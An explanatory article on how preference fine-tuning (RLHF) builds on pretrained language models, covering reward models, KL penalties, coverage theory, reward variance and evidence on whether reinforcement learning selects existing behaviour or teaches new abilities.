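# Pretrained language models as the starting point for learning from human preferences

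## Pretraining, reward learning and the case for combining them

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training a language model. People compare two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the best one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly. The procedure, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

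In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting at random and improves by trial and error. Preference fine-tuning instead starts with a pretrained model, a network that has already learned to predict a very large amount of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists this as one of the key differences between the two settings.

### Tokens and pretraining

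A language model reads and writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned to people's judgments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

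p(w₁ … w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁ … w_{T−1})

Pretraining adjusts the network so that it assigns a higher probability to real text. At each position in the corpus, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Because the correct answer is always the next token in the text, nobody has to label anything, and the corpus can be enormous. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, reports a corpus of over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

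The resulting model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the right answer. One plausible reason prediction alone gets this far is that tasks occur naturally in text. OpenAI's *Image GPT* points out that questions are often followed by answers and passages by summaries.

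### Policies and policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model is already a policy in this sense. Given a prompt x, it assigns a response y the probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens as the model generates them. Each token can count as an action, but preference fine-tuning usually treats the whole response as a single action because the reward arrives only when the response is complete.

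The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average of r(x, y) over the responses that the policy produces. Nobody can compute that average exactly. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives the reason for the case of translation: the number of candidate sentences is exponentially large. Policy-gradient methods estimate it by sampling. They draw some responses from the policy, score them, and shift the parameters so that responses which scored above a baseline become more probable and those below it less so. In symbols, the direction of the shift is the average of

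(r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where b is the baseline, for instance the mean reward, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that would raise the probability of y fastest.

A toy policy has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, so its mean reward is 0.5. It keeps one adjustable number per response and gets its probabilities by exponentiating these numbers and dividing by their sum. The gradient for each number is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean, which gives −0.30, +0.15 and +0.15. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.49, 0.38 and 0.13 and raises the mean reward to 0.64. The best response has the same gradient as the second-best because the policy produces it only a third as often, and a response with probability zero would have a gradient of zero however high its reward.

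### Learning the reward from comparisons

All this presupposes a reward. For a chess game there is one to hand; for a kind reply or a good summary there is not, and a person cannot sit and score every sample, since a training run may draw millions. Hence the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted one to human comparisons by means of an old statistical model of choice, due to Bradley and Terry, and Ziegler and colleagues used the same idea with four options in place of two. The probability that a person picks response y_b from a set of options is

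P(y_b is chosen) = exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ)

and training looks for the r that makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible, that is, for the r that maximises the sum of log P over the comparisons. (The 2019 paper prints this expression as a loss, without the minus sign that a loss needs.)

If a reward model gives four responses scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, it predicts that people will choose them 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. If someone picks the second response, training raises its score and lowers the others, especially the first. With two options, only the difference in scores matters. A lead of 1 predicts a win 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts one 88% of the time. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the data don't determine the reward's zero point. Both groups of researchers therefore rescaled the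 scores to a fixed mean and spread.

Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people for marks out of ten, but two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labelers got used to better or worse samples. Comparisons avoid both problems, though each judgment gives less information. People still make mistakes when comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because they expected some mistakes even when one option is far better.

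### KL divergence

One more quantity is necessary, a measure of how far the tuned policy has moved from a fixed reference policy. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This divergence is the log of the ratio between the probability that the tuned policy gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it, averaged over responses that the tuned policy produces. If there are only two possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, a tuned policy of (0.9, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. Swapping the policies changes the result, so a tuned policy of (0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of 0.51 nats from a reference policy of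 (0.9, 0.1). The divergence is infinite if the tuned policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces.

Preference fine-tuning penalizes the policy π for departing from the reference model π_ref. The policy trains on r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] instead of the reward r(x, y) alone, where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

### How the parts came together

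Pretraining and reward learning from human preferences both predate their combination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of this reward learning to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from preferences between behaviours. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks on tasks without language, training agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on the reward model's output. People saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

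Meanwhile, most reinforcement learning on text did not use human feedback. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained models for translation, summarization and image captioning with BLEU and ROUGE as the reward. These two formulas count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. They found it necessary to start from a model that had already learned next-word prediction, because with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, and a random policy has no realistic chance of finding a good one. By 2018 this was standard advice, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018) lists a pretrained policy as a preferred input to the basic algorithm. However, this pretraining used correct outputs for the task itself, so each new task needed its own set of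 them. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) also reports that improving the metric used as the reward did not always improve the text in the judgement of human readers.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) argued in *Sequence Tutor* that reinforcement learning in the earlier work overwrote what the model had learned from data, which is a problem only if the reward is an incomplete statement of the task. They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained model and penalised the tuned one for its KL divergence from that copy. They rewarded a model that generated melodies for following rules of music theory, and one that generated molecules for scoring well on measures of drug-likeness. A handful of rules can't capture everything that makes a tune good, so it made sense to rely mostly on the data and use the rules only for corrections.

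In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined comparisons made by people with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used it to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw prompts, sample four responses to each from the starting model, and ask people to pick the best.
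2. Take a copy of the starting model, put a new linear layer with random weights on top so that it outputs a single score, and train it on the comparisons.
3. Take another copy as the policy and train it on the penalised reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much any one update changes the policy.
4. In the "online" version, go on collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, and retrain the reward model at intervals.

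GPT-2 thus enters three times over: as the policy's starting point, as the body of the reward model, and as the fixed reference in the penalty. (For the fiction tasks the copies were of a GPT-2 with some further training on novels.)

Later pipelines kept this structure and added stages before it. In the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, which Lambert treats as canonical, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on roughly 10,000 example responses comes first and trains the model to answer prompts rather than simply continue text. The reward model then starts from the SFT model, which usually serves as the reference policy as well. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and takes gradient steps on the comparisons themselves. Lambert describes it as a solution to the same optimization problem, so it still uses a reference policy. Tülu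 3 in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 after it added reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. As of 2026, the leading developers run many rounds of several of these methods, and they still start from a pretrained model rather than random weights.

### The argument for the pretrained start

Most of this literature takes for granted an explanation of why a few thousand human choices should be enough to redirect a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. That explanation can be reconstructed as an argument with three premises. Ranzato and colleagues come close to stating the first premise, and Ziegler and colleagues come close to stating the other two, but neither group states the whole argument.

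1. The pretrained policy already produces good responses often enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen them.
2. The pretrained network's internal features already represent much of what people care about in a text, so a reward model built on them can learn from few comparisons.
3. A penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps the tuned policy among responses of the kind on which the reward model learned, where its scores can be trusted.

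Therefore preference fine-tuning of language models is feasible at an affordable cost in human labels.

Each premise rules out a different failure. If the policy never samples good responses, as with the zero-probability response in the toy policy, even a perfect reward model has nothing to reward. If the features are poor, the reward model has to learn language from the comparisons alone, which would take an impractical number of labels. Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from GPT-2 because "the reward model needs to understand language". If the policy moves too far from its starting point, it produces text unlike anything people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score it.

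The premises also depend on one another. Collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's outputs as it drifts (step 4 above) is another remedy, but it requires more labels, so the penalty is partly a way to save money. The penalty is tolerable only if there are good responses near the starting point. If GPT-2 had written only nonsense, keeping the policy close to it would have been a poor idea.

Preference learning can evidently work without pretraining. Christiano and colleagues' agents learned most of their tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, with nothing like a pretrained language model behind them. The argument for pretraining therefore has to be limited to language. A simulated robot that moves at random does a little better in one clip than in another, and a person can say which. But two random strings from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens are both gibberish,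 so the person has no basis for preferring either.

The conclusion is also limited to whether a model can be moved towards what labelers pick, and what that requires. It leaves open whether what they pick is what anyone wanted. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports in its opening sentence that the tuned models matched the labelers' preferences, "though those preferences did not always match our own".

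## Why the starting model must already produce some good answers

Counting shows why the argument needs its first premise. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ sequences of 24 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. Suppose, generously, that 10⁴⁰ of them would be good continuations of some passage. A policy that picked every token uniformly at random would produce one of these about once in 10⁷³ attempts, so in practice it never would.

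### How far pretraining narrows the search

After pretraining, most possible token sequences have next to no probability. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. After the first token of a reply, the model put about 60% of its probability on the single likeliest next token and more than 90% on the top 16. If the 60% held at each of 24 steps, the reply made up of the likeliest tokens would have a probability of 0.6²⁴, or about 1 in 200,000. If all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary were equally likely at each step, any given reply would have a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁸. But a model can concentrate its probability just as heavily on bad replies as on good ones.

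Ahmadian and colleagues examined whether a strong starting model makes a simpler algorithm sufficient. Policy gradients estimated from a few samples are noisy, and earlier researchers had found that REINFORCE, the simplest form of the method, was unworkable with as many possible actions as language offers. PPO guards against the noise in two ways. It limits the size of updates by clipping, and it uses another network to predict the reward from a partial response, which makes the estimates steadier but biased. Ahmadian and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to weak starting models and tried removing these safeguards. Clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. Training reached a higher reward the less it relied on predicted rewards.

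The paper reports that a plain policy gradient beat PPO in win rate by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points across three combinations of model and dataset, though its listed win rates put the lower figure at 2.8. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4, standing in for a human judge, preferred the model's reply to a reference reply. The largest gap, 52.3% against 32.0%, calls for some caution. The PPO model's replies in that setting averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the plain method, so the PPO run may have gone badly. The experiments also didn't include a weak starting model, so the results are consistent with the premise but don't test it. Simpler methods still caught on. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, also drops the extra network and compares each sample with others drawn for the same prompt.

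### The chance of a success in a batch

Let p be the probability that a single sample succeeds at some pass-or-fail task. The chance of at least one success in N independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample has a 3.5% chance of success, 16 samples have a 43% chance of including at least one success. That falls to 8% when the chance per sample is 0.5%, and to 0.002% when it is one in a million. For an even chance of at least one success, the policy needs about 20 samples at 3.5%, 139 at 0.5% and 693,000 at one in a million.

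The model learns nothing from a batch in which every response fails. Suppose the baseline for each of sixteen samples is the mean reward of the other fifteen. If one sample succeeds, it gets a weight of 1 and each failure gets −1/15, so the update makes the successful response more probable. If all sixteen fail, every reward and baseline is 0, so the update is also 0, apart from any KL penalty, which only pulls the policy back towards its starting point. The rewards and baselines also cancel if all sixteen succeed, but by then the model has little left to learn.

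As the probability p of a good response rises, more batches contain one, so p rises faster. The learning curve should therefore stay flat for a long time and then climb quickly, and a run that ends too early will show only the flat stretch.

### Raising and suppressing the starting probability

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the premise by varying how likely a model was to produce a behaviour before training, then running the same training each time. The model had to produce, word for word, a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*, a behaviour chosen because it is easy to check.

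The experiment used four Qwen models, each with three starting points: the unmodified model, a "raised" version fine-tuned on film quotes, a fifth of which were the target line, and a "suppressed" version trained to make the line less probable. Reinforcement learning then used a sparse reward, which was 0 if the output lacked the line and 1 minus a deduction for extra text if it contained the line. The table shows how often the line appeared in 10,000 samples before and after this training.

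| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every raised model learned the line and no suppressed model did. The unmodified models are more informative. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, stayed on a plateau for about 40 steps and then climbed to near-perfect performance, as the batch arithmetic would suggest. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, learned nothing, so size does not make up for the behaviour being absent from the starting distribution. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but its rate rose twentyfold and might have risen further in a longer run. A count of zero in 10,000 samples shows only that the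 probability is below about 0.03%, so it could be one in a hundred thousand or one in 10⁵⁰.

They repeated the test on a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. The problem asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each reported result comes from 128 samples.

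| Reward used in training | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0.00% |
| Sparse | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.00% |
| Dense | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.00% |

The same pattern holds with the sparse reward, which is given only for the right final answer. But a starting probability of 3.92% led to just 10.2% here, while 3.52% led to 99.9% on the film quote. The starting probability therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't determine the outcome by itself, and there is no single value above which sparse rewards work.

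### Credit for partial success

The last row of the AIME table shows that the kind of reward matters too. A dense reward gives partial credit, so samples that all fail can still receive different scores. For the film quote, Clay and colleagues based the reward on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. An output that stopped after "chocolates" would be 36 characters short of the 68-character target, so it would receive 1 − 36/68, or 0.47, compared with 0 under the sparse reward. With the dense reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward. The drawback is that near misses score almost as high as exact matches, since a single wrong character lowers the reward by less than 0.02. This probably explains why the raised version of the same model did worse on exact matches with the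 dense reward than with the sparse one.

For the AIME problem, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five steps, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the duplicate pair at the origin. The steps were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with later steps worth more so that the policy would not learn to complete only the easy ones. The right answer earned 1, and 118, the answer reached without subtracting the duplicate, earned 0.6. Solutions lost 0.3 for repeating themselves and 0.5 for not presenting a final answer in the required format. With these rewards, the unmodified model rose from 3.92% to 92.2%, and some of its solutions took a different route from the one used to train the raised model.

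Clay and colleagues conclude that dense, accurate rewards can teach behaviour that has vanishing probability at the start. Their results support a weaker claim, because the successful runs started from 0.48% and 3.92%, which are low but not vanishing. With the dense reward, Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.31% to only 7.0%, and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero, probably because ordinary English sentences are all about equally far from the target in edit distance, so the scores could not guide the policy towards it. The suppressed AIME model never found the answer either, though its average reward climbed to about 0.6. That is the reward for answering 118, or for completing all five steps and still getting the answer wrong, so the model seems to have recovered the reasoning without the conclusion.

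Researchers disagree about whether dense rewards created new abilities in these results or strengthened rare ones. Either way, partial credit lets training work with a lower starting probability of success. The reward must still measure progress correctly, and the researchers who designed this one knew the answer in advance and built the reward around it.

### How pretraining comes to cover good answers

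Clay and colleagues set the starting probabilities by hand. Normally pretraining sets them, and the pretraining loss has no term for how well the model will do on later tasks. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a mathematical account of why next-token prediction should help anyway. Their central quantity is the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, for y drawn from π

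Here π̂ is the pretrained model and π is the distribution it should cover, such as that of the training data. The coverage profile is the share of responses drawn from π that are at least N times less likely under π̂ than under π, so a lower value means better coverage.

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining, is the average pretraining loss summed over the tokens of a response. It equals the entropy of the text itself, which no model can reduce, plus KL(π ‖ π̂), the mean log ratio of π to π̂ over responses from the data. The coverage profile is instead the tail probability that this log ratio is at least log N.

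Two models with the same cross-entropy can have very different coverage. Model A gives every response in the data a tenth of its proper probability and puts the rest on text that never occurs there. Model B is almost perfect on 99% of responses but makes the other 1% too improbable by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. Both have a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from the data. At N = 5, the coverage profile, which is the share of responses that a model makes too improbable by at least a factor of N, is 100% for Model A and 1% for Model B. At N = 16, it is zero for Model A and still 1% for Model B. Model B is therefore the better choice for someone who can draw only five samples per prompt, even though the two models have the same cross-entropy.

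Coverage matters for best-of-n because N corresponds to the number of draws. Suppose a prompt has one right answer, and an ideal policy always gives it while the pretrained model gives it 2% of the time, a ratio of 50. The answer counts as uncovered at N = 10, where ten draws find it 18% of the time, and as covered at N = 100, where a hundred draws find it 87% of the time. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that if the number of draws is proportional to N, best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by on the order of Cov_N. This assumes that the reward reliably picks out a correct response when one is drawn.

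According to Chen and colleagues, next-token prediction improves coverage because its loss is logarithmic. If a model makes a training document too improbable by a factor of N, the document's log probability is log N nats lower than under the true distribution. Suppose a model does this by a factor of 1,000 on 1% of a million documents. It falls short by about 6.9 nats on each of 10,000 documents, or 69,000 nats in total. Pretraining selects the model that gives the corpus the highest total log probability, so this model could be selected only if it exceeded the true distribution by 69,000 nats on the remaining documents. It could do that only by fitting accidents of the sample, and Chen and colleagues bound how much any model in the class can gain this way.

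The argument only requires counting the documents that the model covers badly, regardless of how badly it covers each one. Longer documents therefore don't loosen the bound, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length. Ignoring severity also helps when the model misses a response entirely. If a response makes up 0.1% of the data, a sample of 500 documents will miss it 61% of the time. The best-fitting model may then give it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite but the coverage profile only 0.1%.

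All this assumes that the pretraining data already cover the task. If the data contain correct responses 10% of the time, and the model covers the data well, then the model covers correct responses with a loss of about a factor of ten. If the data contain none, the theorem gives no guarantee. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge assuming that the model class can represent the data distribution exactly and that prompts have the same distribution in pretraining as they do later. They prove their result for best-of-n, and they say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning remain unclear. No one can compute the coverage profile for real text, because that would require knowing the true probabilities of the data.

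The theorem also applies to the best-fitting model, which training does not quite produce. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse even as the KL divergence kept falling, and coverage was the better predictor of success when the models were sampled many times. They also prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce poor coverage of long sequences unless it rescales its updates. More pretraining or a lower loss therefore does not guarantee a better starting point.

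### Whether a cleverer algorithm could manage without coverage

The need for a good starting model may be a defect of current algorithms, which mostly rely on good responses turning up by chance. An algorithm that explored more deliberately might do better. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that the answer depends on whether efficiency is measured by the number of rewards an algorithm uses or the number of samples it draws. With human feedback, rewards take labelers' time and samples take computation.

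A worst-case measure of coverage is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best policy and its probability under the starting policy. The best policy is the one that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, so this ratio cannot exceed exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward and β is the weight on the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000.

An algorithm can keep the number of rewards it needs down without good coverage. For an earlier algorithm, XPO, that number doesn't depend on coverage, though nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently. But Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm must either ask for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for language, or in the worst case draw about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, up to limits set by β and the number of features.

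In the proof, the algorithm must find a single good response among a vast number of others. It can shift the policy in any direction in a space of d features, but the good response becomes likely only if the direction is almost exactly right. The algorithm can try directions one after another, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. Or it can sample from the starting model until the good response appears, which takes longer the less likely that model is to produce it.

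Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting model and collects rewards only when the features of a pair differ enough from those it has already collected. Drawing more samples therefore takes more computation but no more labels. On this account, a poor starting model is mainly a computational problem, but only for algorithms designed this way. Online versions of direct preference optimization use a reward for every response they sample, so the number of rewards they need can also be as large as the coverage coefficient.

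The proofs assume that the features are fixed, as if developers retrained only the last layer of the network, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the whole network. They also treat each response as a unit, which can make the probability ratios far larger than they are for single tokens. If the best policy doubles the probability of each of 24 tokens, the ratio is 2²⁴, or about 17 million, for the whole sequence but only 2 for each token. Under a further assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm exploring token by token depends on the per-token ratio. The step-by-step credit in the AIME experiment relied on something similar, because the model rarely produced a complete solution but produced the next correct step much more often.

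### When a reward model scores every sample

Preference fine-tuning is closer to the dense-reward experiments than to the sparse ones, because a reward model scores every sample. Sixteen poor summaries will normally get sixteen different scores, and the update favours the least poor. Similarly, the labelers who chose among four GPT-2 samples could pick a best one even if all four were weak. Many different replies to a prompt can also be good, and p is their total probability, which is usually far greater than the probability of one exact sentence. For these reasons, the threshold is less strict for preferences than for pass-or-fail tasks.

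The scores must still differ among the responses the policy actually produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with reward variance, which is the variance of r(x, y) when y comes from the current policy. Equivalently, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two samples. For a pass-or-fail reward with success probability p, it is p(1 − p), which is almost zero when success is very rare. They prove that the time policy gradient takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times as long.

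Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives a bad reply 60% of the time, an excellent one 0.01% of the time and a fair one otherwise. A reward model that scores bad, fair and excellent replies 0, 0.01 and 1 ranks every pair correctly. A second model scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, so it wrongly ranks fair replies above excellent ones. Yet the reward variance is about 2,000 times higher with the second model, and the gradient that makes fair replies more common is about 100 times larger. The second model therefore improves the policy much faster early in training, but later its error will keep the policy at fair replies.

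Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy that, like the toy policy, has a separate adjustable number for every response. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward if the proxy had the higher variance.

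The same reward model can also work well for training one policy and poorly for another. If the policy in the example gave excellent replies 10% of the time, the accurate reward model's scores would vary widely, and the policy would learn well from them. The quality of the starting policy therefore matters even when the reward model is flawless, and a ranking of reward models is incomplete if it ignores the policy they will train.

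Varied rewards don't guarantee that a model will improve. Clay and colleagues trained models on rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. When they trained OLMo 3, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, on 10,000 varied prompts, its performance collapsed on every benchmark they tracked at around step 400. With only 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge barely declined. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on a similarly narrow set, got better at mathematics. Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model tended to produce at the start. Responses that a model produces often are also rewarded often, so training on a narrow set of prompts tends to reinforce the model's most common responses, which for Qwen were often correct on these problems.

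## Whether fine-tuning selects existing behaviour or adds new abilities

Clay and colleagues' models learned the film quote only if they already produced it occasionally. That fits the common view that fine-tuning picks out things a model can already do and makes them reliable. Others hold that it can give a model new abilities. People debating this often conflate three claims that need different evidence.

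- **Selection:** fine-tuning raises the probability of responses that the base model (the model before the tuning in question) already gives. If so, the base model should solve the same problems as the tuned model when it gets enough attempts.
- **Combination:** fine-tuning joins skills the base model has into responses it would practically never give. The base model should then manage each skill alone but fail the whole task over a great many attempts, while the tuned model succeeds, including on combinations it did not meet in training.
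- **Acquisition:** fine-tuning teaches skills the base model lacks. The base model should fail at the skill even in isolation and with help, and the tuned model should perform it on new material, since otherwise it may only have memorised examples.

Whether fine-tuning selects existing behaviour or adds new abilities may depend on the method. Supervised fine-tuning trains on text the model did not generate, so it can in principle teach the model to give any response. Selection is most plausible for reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own samples.

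### A thousand examples

The best-known statement of the selection view is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment, the tuning that turns it into an assistant, only teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a few examples should be enough to align a model.

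"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a version of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The training used no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They preferred LIMA's reply or called a tie 43% of the time against GPT-4, then the leading model, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

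This shows how little data a pretrained model needs to answer like an assistant. It leaves open whether further tuning can add knowledge, because the experiment wasn't designed to add any. The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 won the other 57% outright.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's examples with fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples from a single task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific examples worked far better on that task. This suggests that tuning teaches more than a general assistant style, but it is consistent with a weaker form of the hypothesis. A thousand worked solutions might teach a model some mathematics or only how to write out its steps.

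### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested selection more directly. They let base models and their tuned versions try each problem many times and compared them on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The chance of passing follows from p, the probability that a single sample is correct, just as it does for a batch in training. Nobody knows p, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one:

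pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct samples out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. The tuned model solves the easy one 90% of the time but never solves the hard one.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
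|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The tuned model leads at first, but it can never pass 50%, and the base model overtakes it at the seventh attempt. If training only selected existing behaviour, making right answers more probable, the tuned model would stay ahead, though its lead would shrink with more attempts. The base model can overtake it only if training has also made some right answers less probable. One possible cause is that the same network handles every prompt, so habits that work on easy problems carry over to hard ones where they fail.

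Yue and colleagues found such crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models trained on verifiable rewards. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

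The model kept improving on first attempts, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank. At 150 steps it had lost only about seven problems, and three of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues tried ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 (256 attempts per problem). The base model had a larger lead in other comparisons. On Minerva, another set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its tuned version by about 9 points at k = 128.

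The lists of solved problems also overlap heavily. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the tuned model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. This is close to what we would expect if fine-tuning selects existing behaviour, although the tuned model also failed on four AIME problems that the base model solved.

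Yue and colleagues don't extend the conclusion to all fine-tuning. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, and its pass@k stayed well above the base model's throughout. Training on another model's text thus widened the range of problems the model could solve, so the limit probably comes from a model learning from its own samples.

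### Lucky answers and tiny probabilities

In mathematics, pass@k counts any right final answer, however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that catches up with its fine-tuned version only at large k might also be guessing.

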